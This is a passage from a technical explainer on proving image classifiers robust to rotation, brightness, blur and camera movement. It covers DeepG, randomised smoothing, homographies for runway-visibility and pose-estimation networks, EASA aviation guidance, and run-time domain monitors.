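Network size is another limit. The CIFAR-10 network that DeepG verified has about 45,000 units. Balunović and colleagues also tried a network with 312,000 units, for rotations of up to 2 degrees. On average, finding the pixel bounds took 25 seconds per picture and passing them through the network took 528 seconds, so faster pixel bounds alone would have saved little time. Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

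### When a proof fails

A failed proof doesn't show that the classifier makes an error. Some rotation may change the label, but the bounds may also include images that no rotation produces, or the verifier may have run out of time or memory.

Comparing proofs with attacks shows how likely each of these is. Balunović and colleagues also tried 100 random transformations on every picture the network classified correctly.

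| Images and changes | An attack succeeded | DeepG found a proof | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| MNIST, shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

For CIFAR-10 rotation, only one of the 74 pictures remained undecided, so nearly all unproved pictures were real failures. For the four combined changes on MNIST, the attack never succeeded, and two thirds of the digits remained undecided. Most of these are probably robust, although 100 random tries are a weak search when four parameters can vary.

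Training also affects how many pictures stay undecided. With data augmentation alone, an attack that shifted MNIST digits by up to 2 pixels succeeded on 4% of them, and DeepG certified 46.5%. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise lowered the attack's success rate to 1% and raised the certified share to 77%. The noise training evidently made the network much easier to verify but hardly changed its measured robustness to shifts. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the pixel bounds resembles noise, so a network that is robust to noise is also robust to the slack. With noise training but no augmentation, DeepG certified only 20.2% of digits, and the attack succeeded on 45.5%.

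When a proof fails, some verifiers return a counterexample, a picture that the network mislabels. The picture may come from the slack, even if no real transformation produces it. Batten and colleagues tested a small network on 50 MNIST digits under shearing. With a single line per side, the verifier proved 20% robust and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines per side, it proved 26% robust. If both runs used the same digits, as seems likely, the first run reported counterexamples for three digits that the network classifies correctly under every shearing in the range. A tester should therefore check that some parameter setting produces the picture, or at least that the network also fails at a setting close to it.

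For the 100 TinyImageNet pictures, the exact worst-case accuracy under rotations of up to 5 degrees is between the certified 18% and the clean accuracy of 59%. Cohen and colleagues report no attack on this network that would lower the 59% bound. A grid search could lower it with little compute, and splitting only the pieces that failed might raise the 18% bound.

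## Statistical guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs, whereas methods that use pixel bounds must pass them through every layer. Smoothing classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem limits how quickly that answer can change as the picture is transformed. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the most frequent answer, not to the network's answer on a single picture.

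The standard version of randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, adds random noise to every pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended the method to image transformations by randomising their parameters, such as the brightness shift or rotation angle.

### Why the vote changes slowly

Take brightness as the only thing that can change. The program draws a shift e from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average 0 and standard deviation s, adds it to every pixel and asks the network f for a label. The smoothed classifier g returns

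g(x) = the label c with the largest Probability[f(T(x, e)) = c]

Call this label A and its probability pA, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B.

If an attacker brightens the picture by a, brightening it again by e is the same as brightening the original once by a + e. The network therefore receives the same family of pictures and labels each one as before, but the bell curve is centred on a instead of 0.

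A loses most if all the shifts that produce it lie on the side away from a. They then fill the bell curve up to the threshold s · F(pA), where F is the inverse normal distribution function. F(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the curve lies, so F(0.5) is 0 and F(0.9) is 1.28. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement costs A more. Moving the curve by a brings its centre a/s standard deviations closer to the threshold, which lowers F(pA) to F(pA) − a/s. By the same argument, B can rise to at most F(pB) + a/s. A stays ahead as long as

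F(pA) − a/s > F(pB) + a/s

which means that a must be smaller than

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB)).

With s = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.26, so brightening or darkening the image by less than about a quarter of the full range cannot change the vote.

A larger s widens the range only if the network can still label the more heavily altered copies. An ordinary network often can't, so smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly without special training, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains for pixel noise. Developers therefore train the network on copies altered by the same kind of random change.

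### How many copies, and how much confidence

Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates it by counting. For brightness, Li and colleagues classify 100,000 copies of each picture and calculate a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Since pB can't exceed 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = s · F(pA).

If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is 0.001 to the power of 1/n, because a label with a smaller probability would appear on all n copies less than once in a thousand attempts. The table shows the resulting range for s = 0.2.

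| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for pA | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.76 |

Widening the range from 0.30 to 0.76 takes a thousand times as many copies, but reducing the chance of a wrong limit from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many for the same range. The lower risk matters for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour. If it certified each picture at 99.9% confidence, up to 108 certificates an hour could be invalid on average. With a one in a billion chance of a wrong limit, the average would be at most one in about 9,300 hours.

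### Changes that compose exactly

The derivation relies on the fact that applying two transformations of the same kind in a row is equivalent to applying a single one of that kind. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. In their method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), they choose the random distribution to suit each transformation.

Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-shaped weights, suits the derivation because squared radii add. A blur of radius 3 followed by a blur of radius 4 equals a blur of radius 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. The amount of blur can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution, which gives a wider certified range than a bell curve of the same variance. On ImageNet, they certified 51.6% of pictures for squared radii up to 36, with a clean accuracy of 59.2%.

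Brightness and contrast together are harder. Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k · (x + b), where e is the base of natural logarithms, k sets the contrast and b the brightness. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂).

The contrast parameters add, but the second brightness shift is multiplied by an extra factor. If the attacker halves the contrast, each random brightness shift is doubled, so the bell curve stretches as well as moves. Li and colleagues first calculate how far the stretching could lower pA, then apply the argument above to the movement.

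These certificates don't account for clipping. In the sunlit road picture described earlier, brightening by 0.2 erased the white line because the concrete and the line were both clipped to 1. Without clipping, their values would be 1.05 and 1.15, and the line would stay visible to the network. The certificate therefore covers the unclipped picture, which an ordinary image file can't store, but not the clipped picture that the file would contain. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as further parameters but report no results.

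Gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power, avoids the problem because the results always stay between 0 and 1. It also composes exactly: applying two corrections in a row is the same as applying one whose power is the product of the two. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certified 66% of ImageNet pictures for powers between 1 and 2.

### Repairing rotation and scaling

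Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives different pixels from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the program interpolates an extra time. The bell-curve argument therefore fails for angles. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing random pixel noise instead of random angles. The guarantee then covers changes to the picture whose Euclidean norm is within the radius R.

Instead of using one huge norm ball, TSS covers the rotated versions of a picture with a chain of small ones:

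1. It picks N evenly spaced angles and rotates the picture by each.
2. At each angle, it classifies up to 10,000 noisy copies and calculates R.
3. It finds a limit M on the distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of the N pictures.
4. If every vote gives the correct label and M is smaller than every R, the balls cover the whole range and the picture counts as certified.

For step 3, TSS places a finer grid of angles inside each gap. Suppose that two neighbouring angles on this grid, w apart, give pictures whose squared distances from one of the N pictures are d₁ and d₂. The squared distance at any angle between them is then at most

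(d₁ + d₂)/2 + L · w

where L limits how fast the squared distance can change. The program calculates L from the picture itself, much as DeepG does for single pixels. The finer grid needs no calls to the network, so it is cheap. On CIFAR-10, with 556 angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, this step takes less than two seconds.

Step 2 takes the most computation. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a pA of 0.9, R is 0.64. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, this allows a change of 0.0017 per value, less than half a step of an 8-bit image. The N angles therefore have to be very close together. To reduce the computation, the program stops drawing copies once it has shown that R exceeds M, and it stops processing the picture as soon as one angle fails.

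The table gives results for 500 test images from each dataset. Before smoothing, ordinary networks of the same design had clean accuracies of 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

| Change | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | Seconds per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 45 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 326 |
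| Rotation ±30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | 46.2% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
| Scaling ±30% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 1,201 |

The brightness result is excellent, provided that pixel values are not clipped. Under Li and colleagues' strongest attack, the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy was 18.4%, whereas the smoothed network's certified accuracy is 70.0%. For rotation, the smoothed network's accuracy under attack was 37.8%, so its worst-case accuracy on these images probably lies between 30.4%, the certified figure, and 37.8%.

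The results for scaling are less encouraging. On ImageNet, smoothing made a proof possible but reduced accuracy under attack from 49.8% for the ordinary network to 36.4%. The likely reason is the heavy pixel noise, which also lowers clean accuracy. Changing the amount of noise doesn't easily solve this. For rotation, smoothing with noise of 0.5 certified 30.4% of images, compared with 9.8% at 0.25 and 20.0% at 1.0.

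Smoothing handles combined transformations better than pixel bounds do. Adding a brightness change of up to 20% to the rotation lowered the certified share on ImageNet only from 30.4% to 26.8%. TSS is also limited by its circular mask, which blackens everything outside the largest centred circle to avoid sudden jumps at the corners. The mask removes about 21% of a square picture, so a sign near a corner would disappear.

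### Transformations without a formula

Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation have no simple rule for what happens when one follows another. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate such a transformation. This surrogate has the form

T(x, k) ≈ H(F₁(k) + F₂(x))

where F₁ turns the strength k into a code, F₂ turns the picture into a code of the same size, and H turns the sum back into a picture. Because the strength enters by addition, the surrogate behaves partly like an additive transformation. A second source of random noise, added to the codes, covers the part that doesn't.

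With F₁ linear, the range is

R = (F(pA) − F(pB)) / (2M), with M = √(1/s₁² + D²/s₂²) at its largest

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the random strength and s₂ that of the noise on the codes. D measures how far the surrogate departs from an exactly additive transformation. If D is 0, the formula is the same as for brightness. Suppose instead that s₁ is 0.2, s₂ is 0.5 and D is 2. M is then 6.4, and with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R falls from 0.26 to 0.20.

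The surrogate is also only an approximation. Hao and colleagues prove that if its output always lies within a distance ε of the true result, the real range is at least R(1 − Cε), where C depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. This bound requires the error to stay within ε for every picture. Measuring the error on sample pictures gives only an estimate of ε, and the error on a new picture could exceed that estimate.

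On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 45.3% of images for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. The last figure is low because the classifier is weak on defocus blur, with only 25.5% accuracy under attack. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for TSS, so a formula specific to the transformation is better where one exists.

Korzh and colleagues consider only transformations that compose exactly, and they handle any combination of these with one procedure, which bounds how fast the vote's probabilities can change along a path of parameters. In their ImageNet comparison, their method certified 69% of images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, against 68% for TSS and 67% for GSmooth. For translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, it certified 49%, against 28% for TSS and 45% for GSmooth. Where no exact formula for the bound is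 available, they estimate it from random samples, which makes their guarantee less strict than that of TSS.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the noisy copies of a radar image used in smoothing with generated views of the same object. This improved accuracy on unaltered images and under every attack tried, although each view takes more computation than a noisy copy. These gains were measured in tests and are not certified. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smooths a network's internal features and the human-readable concepts it uses to recognise birds. The ImageNet figures for rotation and scaling above come from a ResNet-50 and an older graphics card, so they are a poor guide to what a current network could achieve.

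### What a certificate means for a new picture

Smoothing replaces the original network with a new classifier, as *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out, and the certificate applies only to the new classifier. A manufacturer who certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the original network to save time has no guarantee.

Each certificate also applies to only one image. Testers start from upright images with known labels, but a camera may deliver an image that is already tilted, with no upright version or correct label available. A certificate for the tilted image can show at most that the classifier would give the upright version the same label, which may still be wrong.

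Without clipping, a brightness change can be reversed exactly. If the camera's picture is 0.1 brighter than the original, the original is 0.1 darker than the camera's picture, so a certificate for either one with radius R above 0.1 also covers the other. Rotation generally can't be reversed exactly because of interpolation, so, as Fischer and colleagues point out, certifying the rotated picture proves nothing about the upright one.

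Fischer and colleagues' method computes, for each pixel, an interval that contains its value in every upright picture that could have produced the tilted one, and uses these intervals to bound the interpolation error. The classifier then votes over random angles, with pixel noise added within each vote to absorb the error. They acknowledge that this can require a lot of computation at run time and that tight certificates are hard to obtain. The method also assumes that software made the tilted picture from an upright digital one, whereas a tilted camera records the scene directly.

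### Whether a camera has time

Li and colleagues' graphics card processed 100,000 copies of an image in 45 seconds, or 0.45 milliseconds per copy. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each image, enough time for about 70 copies. This is far too few to repeat the laboratory procedure.

Finding the winning label takes far fewer copies than certifying a wide range. If two labels are equally likely, the chance that 11 copies all agree is 1 in 1,024, so 11 matching answers identify the winning label with more than 99.9% confidence. Processing the 11 copies takes 5 milliseconds. If the answers are mixed, the program can draw more copies or report that it has no reliable answer, in which case a car could slow down or wait for the next picture.

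The program can certify brightness before the deadline if the picture is clear. With s = 0.4, certifying a range of 0.4 requires a pA of at least 0.841. Once a few copies have suggested a label, running 40 more takes about 18 milliseconds, and if all 40 agree with that label, they show that pA is high enough at 99.9% confidence. If the true pA is only 0.9, the program needs several hundred copies and misses the deadline on this card.

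Certifying one ImageNet picture against rotation took 39 minutes on average, which is too slow for a camera to do for each picture it takes. A manufacturer could certify test pictures in advance and have the camera compute only the vote over copies with added pixel noise, but certificates for test pictures guarantee nothing about the pictures the camera takes.

Randomised smoothing is especially slow with large models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of copies of each input. If a model takes one second per answer and handles one copy at a time, 100,000 copies take about 28 hours.

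## Deriving a runway classifier's tolerance from camera movement

A proof that a classifier tolerates rotations of up to 10 degrees is useful only if the camera can turn by about that much. For a camera on an aircraft, engineers can calculate the range from wind, turbulence and speed, which determine how far the camera turns and moves. They can then use geometry to calculate how these movements change the picture.

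### From camera movement to pixels

Take a camera whose picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. Its focal length f, the distance from lens to sensor measured in pixel widths, is also 1,000. An object Z metres ahead of the camera and X metres to the side of its line of sight appears

u = f · X / Z

columns from the centre. A runway 45 metres wide, a common width at large airports, is therefore 45 pixels wide from 1,000 metres away.

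If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, X changes by 0.1 metres for every object. An object 10 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.1 / 10 = 10 pixels, and an object 1,000 metres away shifts by 0.1 pixels.

Yaw turns the camera left or right, and it moves objects in the picture by an amount that doesn't depend on their distance. One degree of yaw moves the centre of the picture by 1,000 × tan 1°, or 17.5 pixels, and the sides by about 22 pixels. Pitch does the same vertically. Roll tilts the camera around its line of sight, which rotates the picture around its centre. Flying from 1,000 to 950 metres away from an object enlarges it by a factor of 1,000/950, or 1.05. The table shows how far points in the picture move, in pixels.

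| Camera movement | Centre of the picture | Side edge, 500 pixels from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree of yaw | 17.5 | 22 |
| 1 degree of roll | 0 | 8.7 |
| Approach from 1,000 to 950 metres | 0 | 26 |
| 10 cm sideways, object 10 metres away | 10 | 10 |
| 10 cm sideways, object 1,000 metres away | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For distant objects, the camera's angle matters far more than its position. When a runway is 1,000 metres away, one degree of yaw shifts it as far across the picture as flying 17.5 metres sideways.

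Flight conditions determine how much tolerance the classifier needs. An aircraft flying at 140 knots through a direct crosswind of 15 knots has to point its nose about 6 degrees into the wind to stay in line with the runway. If the camera points along the nose, the runway appears about 108 pixels off centre. As the aircraft approaches from 3,000 to 300 metres away, the runway becomes ten times larger in the image, which takes 45 steps of the size in the table. At 140 knots, the step from 1,000 to 950 metres takes 0.7 seconds.

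Tolerances in pixels also depend on the size of the network's input image. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels reduces the 17.5-pixel tolerance to 3.9 pixels, and shrinking it to 32 pixels reduces the tolerance to 0.56. Resizing does not change roll angles or zoom factors.

### Why homographies cover only flat scenes

As a camera approaches a runway, the near end grows faster in the image than the far end, so a single zoom factor only approximates a real approach. If the runway is 2,500 metres long and its near end is 1,000 metres away, moving 50 metres closer enlarges the near end by 5.3% and the far end by 1.4%.

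A homography does. It is a change of picture that keeps straight lines straight, and it calculates each new position (u′, v′) from the old position (u, v) with nine fixed numbers:

u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

v′ = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

If h₇ and h₈ are zero, the denominator is constant and the formula covers only rotation, stretching, slanting and shifting. Otherwise, the denominator varies across the picture and adds perspective, which makes the parallel edges of a runway converge towards the horizon.

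For a camera that moves in front of a flat surface, Durand and colleagues obtain the nine numbers from a standard formula:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

Here K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its movement, n is the direction the surface faces and d is the camera's distance from the surface. The formula divides the movement by the distance, so moving 10 cm at a distance of 10 metres has the same effect as moving 10 metres at 1,000 metres.

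The surface has to be flat because the shift of each object depends on its distance, which a single picture doesn't record. If all objects lie on a known plane, their position in the picture determines their distance. In other scenes, neighbouring pixels can show objects at very different distances, such as a lamp post 10 metres away and a building 1,000 metres away. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the post shifts by 10 pixels and the building by 0.1, so the new picture shows a part of the building that the post hid in the original.

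If the camera only turns around its lens, t is zero and distance drops out, so the homography is exact for any scene. For a yaw of ψ, the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, takes its value from the point

( f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ), f · v / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ) )

in the original picture. Roll reduces to the ordinary rotation formula.

Runways, road markings and traffic signs are nearly flat, so a homography closely models how their images change when the camera moves. The trees and hangars beside a runway don't lie on its plane, but from far away a small camera movement hardly changes how they line up with it.

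Durand and colleagues use these formulas to calculate straight-line bounds for each pixel, as the piecewise-linear method does for rotation, and pass the bounds to the verifier VENUS. The resulting proof depends on correct code. Their April 2026 list of corrections includes a term that was missing from the limit on how fast a pixel's value can change. If that limit is too low, the bounds may not contain every real picture, and the proof is invalid.

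### The runway-visibility classifier

Durand and colleagues work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, and Safe Intelligence, which verifies neural networks. They trained a classifier to tell whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around and try again.

The pictures came from LARD, a collection of runway images as seen from an aircraft on approach. Durand and colleagues used its synthetic images, rendered from Google Earth, rather than the smaller set from real landings. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels because the verifier couldn't process larger ones. They labelled a runway visible if it covered more than 25 of the 1,024 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and left out the pictures in between. This makes the task easier than a real one, since every approach passes through the sizes they left out.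 The classifier was right on 90.5% of 656 test pictures. It missed 26 of 187 visible runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 pictures without one.

They then tried to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves, for pictures it had classified correctly. They certified 16% of these pictures for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

Durand and colleagues interpret this as limited robustness and a practical vulnerability, but the figures are weaker evidence than that because they show only what the verifier could prove. They don't separate the remaining pictures that produced a counterexample from those that ran out of time, and they include no results from an attack on this classifier. A counterexample could also come from slack in the pixel bounds rather than from a real camera movement.

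The 10 cm result suggests that this slack is a large part of the problem. At a distance of 1,000 metres, moving the example camera 10 cm sideways shifts the runway by 0.1 pixels in the picture, or by 0.003 pixels after the picture is shrunk to 32 pixels wide. A shift this small should almost never change a label, unless the study placed its camera much closer to the ground than an aircraft on approach would be.

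The method's settings could explain the failures instead. In their benchmark tests, Durand and colleagues let each pixel bound be off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they kept this setting for the runway, the verifier had to allow every pixel to vary independently by at least 0.01 in either direction, on top of the movement's effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fooled GoogLeNet with smaller changes.

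Durand and colleagues trained the classifier without any robustness objective, but on pictures randomly altered by shifts, perspective distortion and rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG's results on shifted MNIST digits showed that a network trained this way can withstand most attacks and still be hard to verify. The training is therefore another reason to think the runway classifier may well handle 1 degree of rotation on most pictures. A quick grid search over the angles would show whether it does.

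The ranges are also small for an aircraft. At 140 knots, it travels 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds, and a 2.4-knot change in the crosswind can turn its nose by 1 degree. Such narrow tolerances can still be useful if the test pictures are close enough together for them to overlap.

### Road signs and the benchmark networks

Durand and colleagues also tested networks from an annual competition for verification software, using 100 pictures from each collection. The table gives the share of pictures certified for one network per collection, with angles of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre.

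| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up or down | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is much easier to certify than yaw or pitch. Durand and colleagues say this is because roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture, which developers often include in training. A simpler explanation is that yaw moves the picture further than the same angle of roll, which makes it a harder test. The denominator of their yaw formula reportedly reaches zero only at angles of 72 degrees or more, which implies a focal length of about 49 pixels for a CIFAR-10 picture. At that focal length, five degrees of yaw move the whole picture by more than 4 pixels out of 32, while five degrees of roll move the side edges by only 1.4 pixels and the centre not at all.

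It isn't clear how the proofs failed for the road-sign network. The main results list 178 timeouts, but a more detailed list shows none. With 100 pictures and six movements, there were up to 600 attempts, so even if 178 timed out, most probably ended with a counterexample. Some of these counterexamples may be real errors, and others may come from loose bounds. Filling the empty borders with mirrored content instead of black made no difference.

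The 0% is weak evidence about road-sign classifiers in general because it comes from one small network that takes pictures 30 pixels wide. Durand and colleagues cite earlier findings that such networks fail even under slight pixel noise, so this one will probably fail on the slack alone, however the camera moves. Both networks that Berghoff and colleagues tested stayed correct on nearly all signs under rotation, although testing some rotations is a weaker check than proving correctness for all of them.

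Timeouts matter more for one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks. For yaw, the verifier certified 6 of 100 pictures and timed out on 50, which remain undecided.

### Estimating the aircraft's position

A landing system must determine where the runway is as well as whether it is visible. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested a system that estimates the aircraft's position from a single picture. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway, and a second program uses the runway's real dimensions to calculate where the camera must be for the corners to appear at those points. On unaltered pictures, the median error was about 200 metres, or 5.9% of the distance.

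Theau and Ducoffe, who work at Airbus, varied roll and contrast. They based the roll angles on flight conditions:

- up to 5 degrees for ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence
- 10 to 15 degrees for heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres
- 20 to 30 degrees for severe wind shear or evasive manoeuvres

The paper limits rotation to 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank further in normal operation. This is a much better basis for the limit than visual similarity, though the paper cites no flight data on how often each angle occurs during an approach.

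Theau and Ducoffe's contrast ranges have a weaker basis. The narrowest runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest from 0.4 to 2.5. They say that contrast stands for cloud cover and sun glare, but they don't connect any of these values to a measured light level. A uniform change in contrast also imitates glare poorly.

A picture fails if some combination within the range causes a position error of more than 1,000 metres. Theau and Ducoffe searched for such combinations with GeoRobust, an existing program that divides the range into boxes and tests the middle of each. It keeps dividing the boxes that look most likely to contain the worst case, because the middle gave a large error or the box is still large. They compared it with gradient steps and random tries on 100 pictures. Gradient steps got stuck and did no better than random tries, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for classifiers.

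The system failed well within the range that Theau and Ducoffe call realistic (roll of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4). GeoRobust pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within 2 seconds per picture, so the system failed on about half of the pictures or more. With gradient steps, the median error levelled off at around 500 metres. Under the widest ranges, the system failed on almost every picture.

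A limit of 1,000 metres is very lenient. When an aircraft is 2,000 metres from the runway, its position estimate could be wrong by 900 metres and still pass. But the test counts a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres, even though missing the runway is much less dangerous than reporting a wrong position. The aircraft can detect that it has no position estimate and use another source.

Within 2,600 metres of the runway, about 15 degrees of roll were enough to make 90% of pictures fail, while at longer distances it took about 30 degrees. Small errors in locating the runway's corners should instead cause more failures at longer distances. In the example camera, a 45-metre runway is 45 pixels wide at 1,000 metres, and the program would have to measure half that width to misjudge the distance by 1,000 metres. At 3,000 metres the runway is 15 pixels wide, and an error of less than 4 pixels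 is enough. The failures at close range are therefore probably gross errors, such as a missed runway or corners in entirely the wrong place.

Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust narrows the search to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds, and suggest that a slower verifier could then examine only this part. However, GeoRobust sets boxes aside because others look more promising, and it may return to them later. It hasn't proven the rest of the range safe, so a verifier still has to cover all of it.

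### What European aviation guidance asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from developers in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it isn't yet binding. It doesn't require a specific angle or zoom factor. Applicants define the acceptable levels of stability themselves, but the changes they test should be representative of the operational design domain. An applicant who certifies robustness to 1 degree of yaw for an aircraft that has to land in crosswinds would have to explain why that is enough.

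EASA also asks that the test data be complete and representative. Data are complete if they leave no part of the domain empty, and representative if they follow the distribution of conditions in the domain. A test set with equal numbers of day and night landings may be complete, but it isn't representative if nine landings in ten take place by day.

According to EASA, one way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and count the pictures in each box. Suppose a runway classifier must handle yaw of up to 6 degrees and roll of up to 5 degrees in either direction. Boxes 2 degrees wide give six ranges of yaw and five of roll. Combining these with the 45 distance steps from 3,000 to 300 metres and five levels of light gives 6 × 5 × 45 × 5 = 6,750 boxes for each airport.

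Coverage and proofs could complement each other here. If the classifier were certified for 1 degree of yaw and roll either way around a picture in the middle of a box, the certificate would also cover the angles between that picture and its neighbours. But it would have to cover yaw, roll and distance together, which is much harder than covering each alone. It also wouldn't cover a new background, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds.

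EASA doesn't say how fine the boxes should be or how many pictures each one needs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure. Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide what remains into boxes, with smaller boxes for the more critical parameters. Coverage counts as sufficient only if

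boxes with at least one test case / all remaining boxes = 1

and any empty boxes become a list of further tests to run.

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four of its inputs alone, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 ranges, give 6.1 million combinations, about three times as many as the 1.97 million rows of data they had. Their procedure removed about 60% of the space to be checked. For instance, two aircraft seconds from passing each other can collide only if their altitudes are close, so the procedure excludes larger altitude differences in that case.

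This example is easier to handle than a camera because its inputs are a handful of numbers that follow known equations of motion. The procedure also doesn't cover purely categorical parameters, which have no natural order, such as the airport. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a test case in every box doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, since a fault may not show up at the one point tested.

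Others also find the guidance incomplete. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA doesn't specify tools or processes, and proposes deriving the domain from a description of how the system will be used. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026) still found no comprehensive process that meets both of EASA's requirements for data.

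EASA is preparing binding rules on AI. It published its first regulatory proposal on the subject on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include the robustness duty in Article 15. The consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the person in charge may be far away or absent.

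### When conditions leave the domain

In a summary of its approach for other aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works within its declared operational domain. That evidence doesn't cover conditions outside the domain, so the aircraft needs a way to detect them.

A run-time monitor is usually a simple program that compares measurements, such as bank angle, altitude, distance and light, with the limits of the domain. When a value crosses its limit, the monitor stops the rest of the system from using the classifier's output, and the aircraft switches to another navigation source, hands control to the pilot or abandons the landing. For example, if the domain includes bank angles of up to 5 degrees and a gust banks the aircraft by 8, the monitor discards the classifier's output until the angle is back within 5 degrees.

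The aircraft can often correct for roll instead of switching the network off. Its motion sensors measure the bank angle, so a program can rotate the image back before the network receives it. If the sensors are accurate to half a degree, the classifier only has to tolerate half a degree of roll, plus the interpolation blur and lost corners. The same correction works for yaw and pitch, because the homography for a pure rotation doesn't depend on distance.

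*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* reports a flight test of run-time monitoring by DLR. It shows an aborted landing at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis, because of people on the ground, for whom puppets were used.

A monitor can get bank angle directly from motion sensors, but they can't measure how much glare hides the runway, so the monitor has to estimate that from the image. In the Tesla crashes, the function that makes this estimate warned too late or not at all. An aircraft at 140 knots travels 72 metres during each second of delay.

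A domain monitor also doesn't catch errors the classifier makes inside the domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some certification objectives. Narrowing the domain makes the evidence easier to produce, but the monitor then intervenes more often. If a runway classifier were approved only for bank angles below 1 degree, the monitor would switch it off for much of a gusty approach, when a pilot may need it most.

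## Working back from system safety to permitted perception errors

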